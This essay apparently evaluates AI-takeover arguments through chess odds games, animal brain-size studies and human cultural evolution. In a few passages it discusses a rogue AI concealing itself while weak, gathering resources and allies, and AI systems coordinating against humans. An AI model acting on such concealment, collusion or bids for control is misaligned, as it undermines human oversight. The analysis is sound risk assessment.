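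The value of an advantage also depends on whether its owner can use it. Kaufman, in a passage that titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Even in a game with fixed rules, the rate at which skill can replace material varies with the time limit, the number of pieces, the weaker player's competence and how well the stronger player's skill fits the opponent. That fit seems to account for much of the difference between Stockfish's and Leela's results at queen odds.

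### Is the world harder or easier than chess?

titotal thinks the real world favours intelligence in ways that chess does not. It has secret information, many more possible strategies, new technology and betrayal. Tic-tac-toe illustrates the point about strategies. The game is so small that a child can learn to draw against any AI, while chess has enough possibilities for an expert to crush an amateur, and the world has vastly more than chess. On this reasoning even a small lead in intelligence could be decisive.

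But having more options doesn't always help the cleverer player. In chess, every move works as intended and both players can see the whole board, whereas real plans depend on things no one can predict, such as next year's weather or whether an accomplice loses his nerve. A plan with twenty precise steps may be less likely to work than a crude one backed by plenty of force. Some progress also has to wait for real-world events. Grace expects AI to speed up science where thinking is the main bottleneck, and gives medicine as an example of a field where it isn't.

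Leela also had a great deal of practice. By December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million games, and its developers had trained it against programs that imitate human players. It could lose any number of games without hurting its chances in later ones. An AI planning a takeover might practise hacking or persuasion, but it couldn't rehearse the whole attempt, and if humans caught it once, its position would probably become much worse. Leela's results show how well a system can perform after extensive training on the exact contest it faces. Stockfish's failure at queen odds may be a better guide to how an AI would perform on its first attempt at an unfamiliar contest.

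titotal expects the imbalance to be enormous if humans discover a rogue AI early. The world's armies would be on one side, and the AI would still depend on humans for electricity and servers. It is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile", as titotal puts it. One reader replied that a malevolent AI would not announce itself while it was weak. In chess both players know that the game has started. A contest for control could be well under way before one side notices, and by then the AI might be the one with the extra queen.

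Chess players also cannot recruit. Captured pieces leave the board, and a player can gain material only by getting a pawn to the far side. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, captured pieces join the captor's side. This is closer to the scenario in takeover arguments, where an AI wins money and spends it on allies. Whether that favours the AI depends on how easily it can win resources in the first place.

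The prize matches also ban players from consulting a chess program, a kind of help humans would certainly use in a real conflict. An amateur with an extra queen who could ask Stockfish for every move would almost certainly beat Leela. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with humans might likewise defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't. Karnofsky rules this out by assuming that the AI systems humans turn to for help would be coordinating with the other AIs.

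## When larger brains help animals and when they do not

A chess match shows how much skill helps in one environment with fixed rules. Biologists can compare many environments, because people have carried animals all over the world and recorded which ones survived. Researchers have also bred fish for brain size and counted how many a predator ate. In these studies, larger brains help more often than not, but they sometimes make no difference and occasionally seem to do harm.

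### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

The usual explanation for the benefits is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, according to which large brains evolved because they help animals cope with new or changing conditions. An animal that learns quickly can switch to a different food when its usual food runs out, or recognise an unfamiliar predator after one narrow escape. If this keeps it alive longer, it has more time to breed. A large brain should therefore help most where conditions change and least where inherited habits already work well.

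"Large" normally means large for the animal's body, since bigger animals tend to have bigger brains whatever their abilities. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008), Sol, Bacher and colleagues estimated that a mammal's brain mass is proportional to its body mass to the power of 0.667. A mammal eight times as heavy as another should therefore have a brain about four times as heavy (8^0.667 ≈ 4). If its brain is five times as heavy, its relative brain size is 25% larger than the other's.

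Birds fit the hypothesis fairly well. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007) compared adult death rates in more than 300 wild populations of 220 species and found that they were lower in larger-brained species. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared the brain sizes of over 1,200 species with satellite measurements of how much plant growth varies over time. Species that live with more variation tend to have larger brains. This might be because variable places favour large brains, or because birds that already had large brains were the ones able to move in.

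### What brain tissue costs

Large brains have drawbacks as well as benefits, which is why not every animal has one. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, according to figures cited in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016). Large brains also take a long time to grow. Mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies and nurse their young for longer, even after allowing for body size.

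One mathematical model of brain evolution assumes that a larger brain stores more useful knowledge but uses more energy, so an animal should have the smallest brain that allows it to thrive. The model predicts larger brains where knowledge helps an animal get more calories. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, most of which live largely alone. Species in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, had larger brains. Sociability made no detectable difference to brain size.

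Comparisons like this can't show how a larger brain affects an otherwise similar animal, so researchers in Sweden bred guppies for brain size. Because a living guppy's brain can't be weighed, they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents, then selected the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained fish differed in brain size by 9%.

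The large-brained fish did better on a learning test, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that guts were 8% smaller in the females and 20% smaller in the males, and that the fish had 19% fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit the expensive tissue hypothesis, which holds that a large brain can evolve only if other organs that use a lot of energy shrink. Shrinking the gut is a problem because it supplies the energy that the brain uses.

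Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, looked for ways the fish might make up for this. They found no clear sign that large-brained guppies ate more or digested their food better, although they had only 12 measurements of digestion. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, but the difference in size was gone by the age of two years.

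Learning has disadvantages of its own, apart from those of a larger brain. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports that fruit flies that repeatedly had to learn had lower fitness than genetically similar flies that did not. Flies from lines bred for better learning also compete less well as larvae and die younger, even when they don't use the ability.

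Flies that evolve to survive better can also become worse at learning. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from long-lived lines were almost 40% worse at learning early in life. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reported that flies that adapted to poor food over many generations also became worse learners.

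The drawbacks of greater intelligence, however, depend on the species and on how evolution or breeding produces it. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that became faster learners within ten generations of selective breeding. Their brains were no larger than those of ordinary wasps, and the researchers found only modest trade-offs with other traits.

### Animals in new places

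Introduced species are a good test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis because they face new food, predators and diseases at once. Sol and colleagues gathered records of more than 400 introductions of 66 mammal species. They counted an introduction as a success if it established a lasting population, and excluded any from the previous 20 years because the outcome might not yet be clear. About 77% of the introductions succeeded.

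Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, while absolute brain size made no difference. The result held after Sol and colleagues accounted for region, the relationships between species, and other factors such as diet and number of young. But the number of animals released was an even stronger predictor, since even a clever species needs enough founders to survive some bad luck.

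Earlier research found the same pattern in birds. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) studied innovation itself instead of using brain size as a stand-in. Among 247 bird species that people introduced outside their native ranges, the more innovative ones were more likely to establish themselves.

*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) has the most informative results on environment-relative advantage. It covers 561 introductions of 72 amphibian and reptile species and estimates the effect of brain size separately in seven regions of the world. The slopes below show how steeply the odds of success rise with relative brain size, after adjusting for the number of introduction attempts. A negative slope means that species with relatively smaller brains did better.

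| Region | Slope | Does the 95% interval include zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.3 | Yes |
| Central and South America | 3.0 | No |
| South and Southeast Asia | 2.6 | Yes |
| Oceania | 1.36 | Yes |
| North America | 0.65 | No |
| Europe, North Africa and northern Asia | 0.28 | No |
| Australasia | −1.4 | No |

Larger brains went with success in six of the seven regions, but in three of those six the evidence is too weak to rule out no effect. Sub-Saharan Africa has the steepest slope in the table but only two recorded failures, and South and Southeast Asia had only one. Larger brains fairly clearly helped in the other three regions and fairly clearly didn't in the seventh. Even among the three where they helped, the slope is more than ten times as steep in Central and South America as in Europe, North Africa and northern Asia.

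Amiel and colleagues suggest that Australasia is different because resources there are scarce. An animal that struggles to find enough food may do better with a smaller brain, which uses less energy. They point out that rodents and birds long established in Australia have also evolved to have fewer young, which could be another way to save energy. The explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result, and something else about Australasia could be responsible.

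Brain size has also failed to predict success in some other groups. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports on an analysis of 133 fish introductions in which brain size had no effect on success. The analysis covered only 17 species, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, a 2023 study of parrots in the United States, found no sign that larger-brained species were more likely to form breeding populations. How long ago a species had first arrived did matter. The researchers call their model cursory, and all parrots may be clever enough to live in cities.

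### Two ways to survive a winter

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that animals in places with harsh and unpredictable winters will have large brains. Grouse are a problem for it because they live all year in some of the coldest and most changeable places on Earth, but have some of the smallest brains of any bird for their size.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, tested whether grouse were an oddity. They studied 1,280 non-migratory bird species and divided the world into six zones, from warm and stable to cold and variable. For each zone, they compared the brain sizes of the local species with 10,000 random samples from the worldwide list. In most of the world, brain sizes followed a bell curve, with most species near the middle. In the coldest and most variable places, species had either large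 or small brains, with very few in between.

The large-brained birds are more common than the small-brained ones. They get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of finding food. The small-brained birds instead eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but take a large gut to digest. They have large bodies, which lose heat more slowly and store more fat. They also produce many young, so the population can recover after a winter that kills a lot of adults.

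A bird can't easily combine the two strategies. A large gut and a large brain both use a lot of energy, and large-brained chicks need long, demanding care. In the worldwide sample, small-brained species could eat any proportion of leaves and twigs, while large-brained species could not live mainly on them. A bird with a medium-sized brain may therefore lack the ingenuity for the first strategy and the gut size for the second.

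Many small-brained birds in the tropics reproduce slowly and eat well, a combination that disappears in places with hard winters. So to survive the cold, small-brained birds also need large bodies, large guts and large families.

Evidence from migratory birds supports the idea that winter is responsible. Fristoe and Botero examined 623 migratory species and found that brain sizes followed an ordinary bell curve even among those that breed in the far north. These birds leave before the worst weather. For a bird that stays, winter is a decisive environment, because success in July does not make up for starving in January.

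The result also shows why averages can mislead. Sayol and colleagues found that brains are larger on average where conditions vary more, which is compatible with a minority of species thriving there with very small brains. The average alone would wrongly suggest that a small brain is a handicap for grouse in the Arctic.

### Guppies and a predator

Birds and reptiles differ in many ways besides brain size, so these comparisons leave room for other explanations. The guppies bred in Sweden offer a more direct test. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, built six artificial streams and put 800 adult guppies that had never met a predator into each. A quarter were large-brained females, a quarter were small-brained females, and the rest were large- and small-brained males.

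For the first six weeks the fish lived without a predator, and almost all survived regardless of brain size. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. After about 13 weeks the estimated survival rates were as follows.

| | Small brains | Large brains |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

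Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average, and about 15% more of them were alive at the end. Large-brained males showed no clear benefit, since the small difference between the two groups of males could easily be due to chance. A likely reason is that the males bred for large brains had also become more colourful. Bright colours attract predators as well as females, so the extra visibility may have cancelled out any benefit of being cleverer.

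The researchers fed the fish almost as much as they could eat every day, which reduced the disadvantage of having a small gut and a brain that uses a lot of energy. The test also left out the effect of large-brained females having fewer young. Suppose that a female's success is her chance of surviving multiplied by her number of young. With 15% better survival and 19% fewer young, a large-brained female would have 1.15 × 0.81, or about 93%, of the success of a small-brained one. She would need a survival advantage of about 23% to match the small-brained female. This calculation is crude because it ignores how long the survivors go on breeding, but it shows that a real advantage against predators can still be too small to make up for having fewer young.

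A later experiment found a more complicated pattern, which depended on the females' body size. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, put ordinary guppies in a tank with a cichlid until about 13–23% were left. They compared the survivors' brains with those of guppies that could see and smell the predator but were safe from it. Among larger females, survivors had larger brains for their size than the safe fish, while among smaller females, survivors had slightly smaller brains. Males again showed no difference.

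Not all fish show the same pattern as the guppies. Vega-Trejo and colleagues mention that male killifish in Trinidad evolved smaller brains at sites with predators, and that exposure to predators was also associated with smaller brains in sticklebacks. Even for avoiding predators, the value of a larger brain seems to depend on the animal's species, sex and size, and on what else it needs energy for.

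### Extinction

Many of the world's largest mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a period of rapid climate change in which humans also spread to new continents. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brain sizes of 50 of the extinct species with those of 291 living ones. Brains don't fossilise, so the study used the space inside the skull to estimate brain size.

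The size of the difference depends heavily on the method of comparison. In the simplest calculation, living species have brains 83% larger than those of extinct species of the same body size. The difference falls to 53% after accounting for each species' order, such as carnivores or primates, and to 14% after accounting for the full family tree.

The figure falls so far because whole branches of the evolutionary tree fared differently. For example, ground sloths and glyptodonts (giant relatives of armadillos) belonged to small-brained groups that lost all their giants. The largest ground sloth in the data weighed 4.6 tonnes, while its largest living relative in the data, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kg. Elephants have large brains, and some survived. But sloths and elephants also differ in many other ways, so the 14% figure is the safest guide to how much brain size itself might have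 contributed.

Body size mattered much more than brain size. A model with body size and ancestry accounted for about 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to about 84%. Dembitzer and colleagues also found no sign that brains had been growing faster in the species that survived. Those species had evolved large brains long before, for other reasons, and the brains turned out to be useful.

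Among mammals alive today, larger brains seem instead to go with a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 474 species and their extinction risk on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. They used path analysis, a statistical method that compares possible chains of cause and effect. Brain size had no direct effect on risk in the sample as a whole. But species with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species that reproduce slowly were at greater risk. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk, though humans are an obvious exception.

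The chain makes sense for animals that people hunt. In the 228 species threatened by hunting and other direct exploitation, slow reproduction clearly raised the risk. If hunters kill a tenth of a population every year, a species that raises a single infant every few years cannot replace the losses the way a fast-breeding species can. One of the researchers told Inside Science that large brains had become "a burden for mammals".

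The researcher Eric Abelson found the same reversal by comparing the distant past with the present. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, carnivores with larger brains were less likely to go extinct over the last 40 million years. A doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction in weasel-sized species but made little difference in the very largest ones. Among living mammals, however, he found that species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to be endangered. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* adds that small mammals with large brains seemed to be worst off.

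These findings are only loosely consistent, because humans also hunted mammals during the earlier extinctions. Perhaps clever animals could learn to avoid a few people with spears, while modern hunting kills animals faster than they can learn or breed. The most vulnerable large mammals with small brains may also have already died out, so comparisons of living species omit them. In either case, larger brains had protected carnivores for 40 million years but did not protect mammals in general once humans dominated their environment, because being somewhat cleverer than other mammals is little help against a far more capable rival.

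### What brain size can stand for

This evidence would mean less if brain size had little to do with intelligence, and biologists disagree about how closely the two are related. The guppy learning test shows how hard this is to settle, even in an experiment. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and gave food at only one end. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded where each fish went first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often.

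Two critics, Healy and Rowe, suggested other explanations. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or large-brained fish might have been hungrier or relied more on sight. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten during training, because it got no food at any other time, and that a separate test found no difference in willingness to feed. They added that large-brained males got through a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was a female. This is a good answer to the objection about feeding, but it is harder to tell from a few tasks whether the large-brained fish were better at learning in general.

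The choice between relative and absolute brain size is a bigger problem for comparisons between species. Basava and colleagues cite research on mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted performance on tests of self-control, but relative brain size did not strongly predict it. Sol and colleagues found that relative brain size predicted the success of introduced mammals, while absolute brain size did not. So the best predictor of survival in a new place may not be the best predictor of performance on an intelligence test.

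Large brains might also help for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Amphibians and reptiles have no close equivalent of the forebrain regions that biologists usually credit for flexible behaviour in mammals and birds. Amiel and colleagues therefore accept that sharper senses or better control of movement might explain their results. Conversely, the wasps learned faster without having larger brains, so animals can differ in ability without differing in brain size.

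The differences in brain size in these studies are also small. The guppies' brains differed by only 9–14%, which, like IQ differences among living humans, is a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gap. In most of these tests, animals succeed merely by persisting. Lizards can establish themselves on a new island by finding enough food and mates, without taking control of the island from other animals.

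Even so, the evidence counts against assuming that more intelligence always brings more success. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that larger brains help more in unfamiliar and changing conditions, and most of the introductions fit this prediction. The exceptions involve places where food is scarce, species that can live on twigs, and threats that favor fast breeding. In these cases, intelligence either helps little or has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Only the first explanation carries over easily to AI. It is Grace's point about headroom, since greater intelligence can do little to improve how an animal eats conifer needles.

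### Whether AI systems pay the same price

Running a more capable AI system usually takes more computing power and electricity, much as more brain tissue takes more energy. AI also faces a trade-off between ability and numbers, as guppies do, because a fixed amount of hardware can run fewer of Karnofsky's copies if cleverer copies each need more computing power.

The comparison favours AI in other ways. In Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' study, large brains make extinction more likely mainly by slowing reproduction, because a large-brained mammal has to carry, feed and raise every infant separately. Developers can copy a trained AI system without training each copy. They can also use a large model for hard problems and a cheaper one for routine work, whereas a guppy has the same brain whether it is escaping a cichlid or eating flakes.

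The operating cost that Mery and Kawecki measured in flies has a closer parallel in AI systems, which use more computing power and time when they reason for longer. In a fast contest, the delay can outweigh the benefit of a better answer. This is one reason the same system might do well at planning a campaign but badly at a task that must be done within a fraction of a second.

The greatest difference is that an animal has to fuel its brain with what its own gut can extract, while people supply an AI system's electricity and hardware. A large brain becomes a liability almost immediately in a poor environment, but people will keep supplying an AI system for as long as they find it worthwhile. Generalizing from animals would therefore probably lead us to overestimate how often greater intelligence would be a disadvantage for AI. The animal evidence does suggest that it could be a disadvantage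 where the supply is poor or someone can cut it off. A long power cut would be terrible for people, but most of them could survive for a while, whereas a data centre would stop as soon as its backup ran out. A robot that does all its own thinking in a jungle is even more like an animal, because it has to think and move on the same battery.

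## Why humans dominate other species

Writers on AI often use human dominance over other mammals to explain what humans might face from AI. The most common version, which Yudkowsky used in his reply to Chollet, compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are strong, social and clever, but their survival depends largely on what people do to their forests. The argument has five steps.

1. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees.
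2. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and not the other way round.
3. The difference in intelligence explains the difference in control.
4. Some AI systems will be more intelligent than humans in the same sense, and by a large enough margin.
5. Those systems would therefore control what happens to humans.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is a causal claim based on a single case. The fourth depends on the third, because an AI would have to exceed humans in whatever gave humans control.

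### Chimpanzees and leopards

The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* examines whether intelligence has let other species dominate. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions and are presumably smarter than both, but the cats kill them fairly often. Chimpanzees haven't driven the cats out or reshaped the forest to suit themselves. The author, who admits they are not an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it.

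If control rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should have some of the power over leopards that humans have over chimpanzees, but they don't. Studies of animal brain size also suggest that control doesn't rise steadily, since larger brains often improved an animal's chances of survival without giving it control of its surroundings. The essay therefore suggests a threshold, with humans on one side and all other animals on the other. There might be another threshold between humans and future AI systems, but the author has seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of one.

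Commenters disagreed about what the human threshold was. One suggested weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and thought a bow and arrow would be enough. Another suggested shelter and stored food, and several chose the ability to build up knowledge over generations. A different commenter objected that most real contests are more like the game of chicken than chess. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly locked the steering wheel beats a cleverer one who can still steer, because the cleverer driver will swerve to avoid dying.

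### The cultural niche

Humans left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and now have a larger range than any other land vertebrate. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) attribute this spread to accumulated knowledge. In their view, people survive by copying techniques that earlier generations improved little by little, often without knowing why the techniques work. Researchers such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead credit "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect and so invent what a new place requires. Boyd and colleagues reply that no individual is clever enough to do this in even one habitat.

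They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made their best parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow and smelled it to check that it was still in use. He felt out the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the hole moved.

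Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, with a select crew, a large library and three years of food. The men had two years to learn how to live on the island, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903–04. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him their methods, including sewing clothes from animal skins, catching seals and driving dog sleds, and his expedition survived. The comparison isn't perfect, because land that supports small groups of hunters might not have fed the crews of two ships, however well they hunted.

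A group can also lose knowledge that none of its members can recreate. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but didn't know how to make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams, and their numbers fell. Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, and the population grew again, though there is no reason to think that anyone's intelligence had changed.

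Henrich has used a mathematical model to argue that the Tasmanians similarly lost much of their technology because their population was small and isolated. That case is weaker, because critics have found small populations with highly complex technologies, and the effect of population size shrinks under more realistic assumptions, as Houkes (2012) notes in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*.

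The timing of human dominance also suggests that intelligence was not enough. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without culture. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He is probably exaggerating, at least about the later part of that period, because foragers had spread across most of the world long before anyone farmed. But the largest gains in human power came too quickly for changes in the brain to explain them.

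### Burke and Wills

The Burke and Wills expedition of 1860–61 is a well-documented example of capable people failing where others lived comfortably. The colony of Victoria wanted to be the first to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the expedition left Melbourne with 27 camels, 50 gallons of rum to revive the camels, and an oak table. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had no experience of exploration. He set up a depot at Cooper Creek and went on to the north coast with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left.

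Burke, Wills and King dug up a month's supplies and set out for a settlers' outpost at Mount Hopeless, 240 km away. When the food ran out, Henrich and McElreath write in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, the men failed to trap birds and rats and could not work out how to catch the fish in the creek. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish. The explorers had also seen the Yandruwandha make bread from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, so they began to prepare it themselves. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died at the end of June. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

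Nardoo contains an enzyme that blocks the absorption of vitamin B1. Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), explains that people made it edible by pounding the spore cases, sluicing them with water and baking the result. They pounded the cases on stone slabs about 50 cm long, which they kept at the main camps because the slabs were too heavy to carry around. They caught fish by stretching a fine net of plant fibre across a waterhole overnight. The National Museum of Australia says that the explorers Burke and Wills ate nardoo raw, while Henrich and McElreath say that they processed it improperly. In either case the harm built up over weeks, which made it hard to find the right method by trial and error.

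Two other members of the expedition did survive on nardoo. Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke, and their Aboriginal tracker, Dick, took them to local people before going back for help. When he returned with a doctor, they had been living for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day.

Burke was an unusually bad explorer, which weakens the example. The National Library of Australia's *Inland adventures* says that historians generally blame the failure partly on his poor leadership and lack of bush knowledge. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* notes that he took no Aboriginal guide north from Cooper Creek. He and his companions also met the Yandruwandha's friendliness with suspicion and sometimes hostility. A better leader might have brought everyone home, but probably by avoiding the need to live off the desert or by relying on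 people who knew how. The camels were an advantage for crossing the country and could be eaten, but they were little help in finding other food there.

Search parties looking for Burke found good grazing country, and more European settlers followed. The Yandruwandha were far better than the Europeans at living on Cooper Creek, but neither this advantage nor the explorers' deaths determined who would control the land.

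### An experiment with totem poles

Lost expeditions are a messy test because illness, bad luck and bad leadership all affect the outcome. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared individuals and groups under controlled conditions. They had 300 students play a computer game for 45 minutes, in which they tried to build a valuable totem pole. Players started with six materials and could combine up to four items at a time, including repeats, so they initially had 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 = 209 possible combinations.

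Most combinations produced nothing, but a few produced a new item that players could use in later combinations. For example, two refined stones made a stone tool. Combining a stone tool with a string and a bough made a hand axe, which could cut logs. Even the simplest log required at least eight discoveries. A player's score was the value of their best totem pole plus 15 points for each discovery.

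Sixty students played alone. The rest played in groups, under four sets of rules about what they could see of each other's work. Derex and Boyd also simulated bots that combined items at random.

| Players | Built a totem pole | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bots alone | None | 51 |
| Bots in groups of six | Almost none | 99 |
| People alone | 18% | 181 |
| Groups of six who saw items but not how to make them | 65% | 654 |
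| Groups of three who saw how to make items | 70% | 774 |
| Groups of six in changing pairs who saw how to make items | 100% | 1,275 |
| Groups of six who saw how to make items | 87% | 1,461 |

The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250, and 70% of people in fully informed groups of six scored at least that much. The groups therefore did more than spread what their cleverest member would have discovered alone. People who could see finished items but not how to make them scored less than half as much on average as those in the fully informed groups, and none beat the best solo player.

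Reasoning and social learning each made the other more valuable. Being in a group about doubled the bots' average score but multiplied the people's by eight. Derex and Boyd caution that the game may have favoured reasoning, because common sense about stones and string often gave the right answer. They expect a smaller gap between people and bots in a task such as building a kayak, where it is harder to see why each feature matters.

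The groups also had an advantage in labour. Six people playing for 45 minutes put in four and a half hours of play in total, and the experiment did not test what one person could do with that much time. This matters for AI because a single system might work much faster or longer than a person.

### Why copying is not enough

Henrich and McElreath describe a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which copying others doesn't make a population more successful, even though it takes less effort than working everything out alone. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10 points and working it out uses up 3, so that someone who learns alone ends up with 7. An imitator avoids this loss, but gets the 10 points only if the copied behaviour still suits current conditions.

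When imitators are rare, they mostly copy people who have just worked out the answer, so they net almost 10 points and become more common. As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and more of what they copy is out of date. They stop spreading when only 70% of it is right, because they then net 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Everyone now nets 7 points, as they did before anyone imitated. Copying helps the population only if it also produces better knowledge, for example by letting each generation improve on the last one's bows, or by letting people copy when a problem is hard and experiment when it is easy.

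Copying also helps only if the person being copied knows something useful. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers that had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Social learning helped most when the foragers could take in a moderate amount of information about each mushroom. Foragers that could take in very little knew nothing worth copying, and those that could take in a lot didn't need to copy.

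Intelligence can even be a disadvantage. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, give the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it safe by leaching and toasting it for a long time. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste are harmful over the long term, so a clever cook who saved time by stopping once the bitterness had gone would slowly poison the family.

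Chimpanzees have traditions and do a little teaching. But according to *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022), there is no evidence so far that they have improved their techniques over generations beyond making tools with three parts. The paper attributes this more to chimpanzees' society than to their brains, because rank and aggression prevent the close, patient watching that accurate copying requires. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other males use tools in his lifetime, whereas a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300.

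The third step of the chimpanzee argument is therefore too simple. Humans control chimpanzees because human populations accumulate knowledge, which requires not only intelligence but also many people, tolerance and time.

### Where human control stops

Even with all this knowledge, humans do not control every species. They have deliberately eradicated only two viruses in the wild, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, which were declared eradicated in 1980 and 2011. Smallpox was well suited to eradication because it infected only humans, its symptoms were easy to recognise, and vaccination gave lasting protection. Health workers could vaccinate the people around each case until the virus had no one left to infect. Rinderpest also had a good vaccine, and it did not persist in wild animals once enough cattle were immune.

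Rats, mosquitoes and most harmful microbes have proved much harder to get rid of. People have cleared rats from some islands, but most large cities still have them. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, still kills about 600,000 people a year. These species are less intelligent than humans, but they breed quickly, live in huge numbers and often shelter where people can't attack them without harming themselves. When a poison or drug kills most of them, the survivors pass on their resistance. Humans have wiped out other species, such as the dodo, without trying to. How hard a species is to eliminate depends much more on how it lives and breeds than on how intelligent it is.

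One species can control another without eliminating it. There are more than a billion cattle, and people decide when most of them breed and die. Chimpanzees survive but have no influence over the logging decisions that could destroy their forests. City rats are very hard to eliminate but have no say in how people run the city. AI systems that controlled humans in this way would have taken over, even if humans were as hard to eliminate as rats.

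Rats and mosquitoes are therefore better evidence against the claim that a takeover must end in human extinction than against takeover itself. They are an imperfect guide even to extinction, because humans breed slowly and most depend on farms and power stations that an enemy could destroy. But there are more than eight billion humans, and unlike rats they can understand what an enemy is doing and plan a response.

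### What AI systems inherit

One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that AI could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't. Humans already do, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Another commenter thought that speed might be enough, since someone who woke up for only one day a month, while everyone else carried on as normal, would soon be overwhelmed by the changes.

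AI systems also start with much of human culture. Developers train language models on far more text than any person could read. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a third commenter noted, whereas copying an AI could take minutes or seconds. The copy has everything the original learned in training, including skills nobody could put into words. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the people who knew how to build one died, but a model's skills survive a server failure if the developer has a backup.

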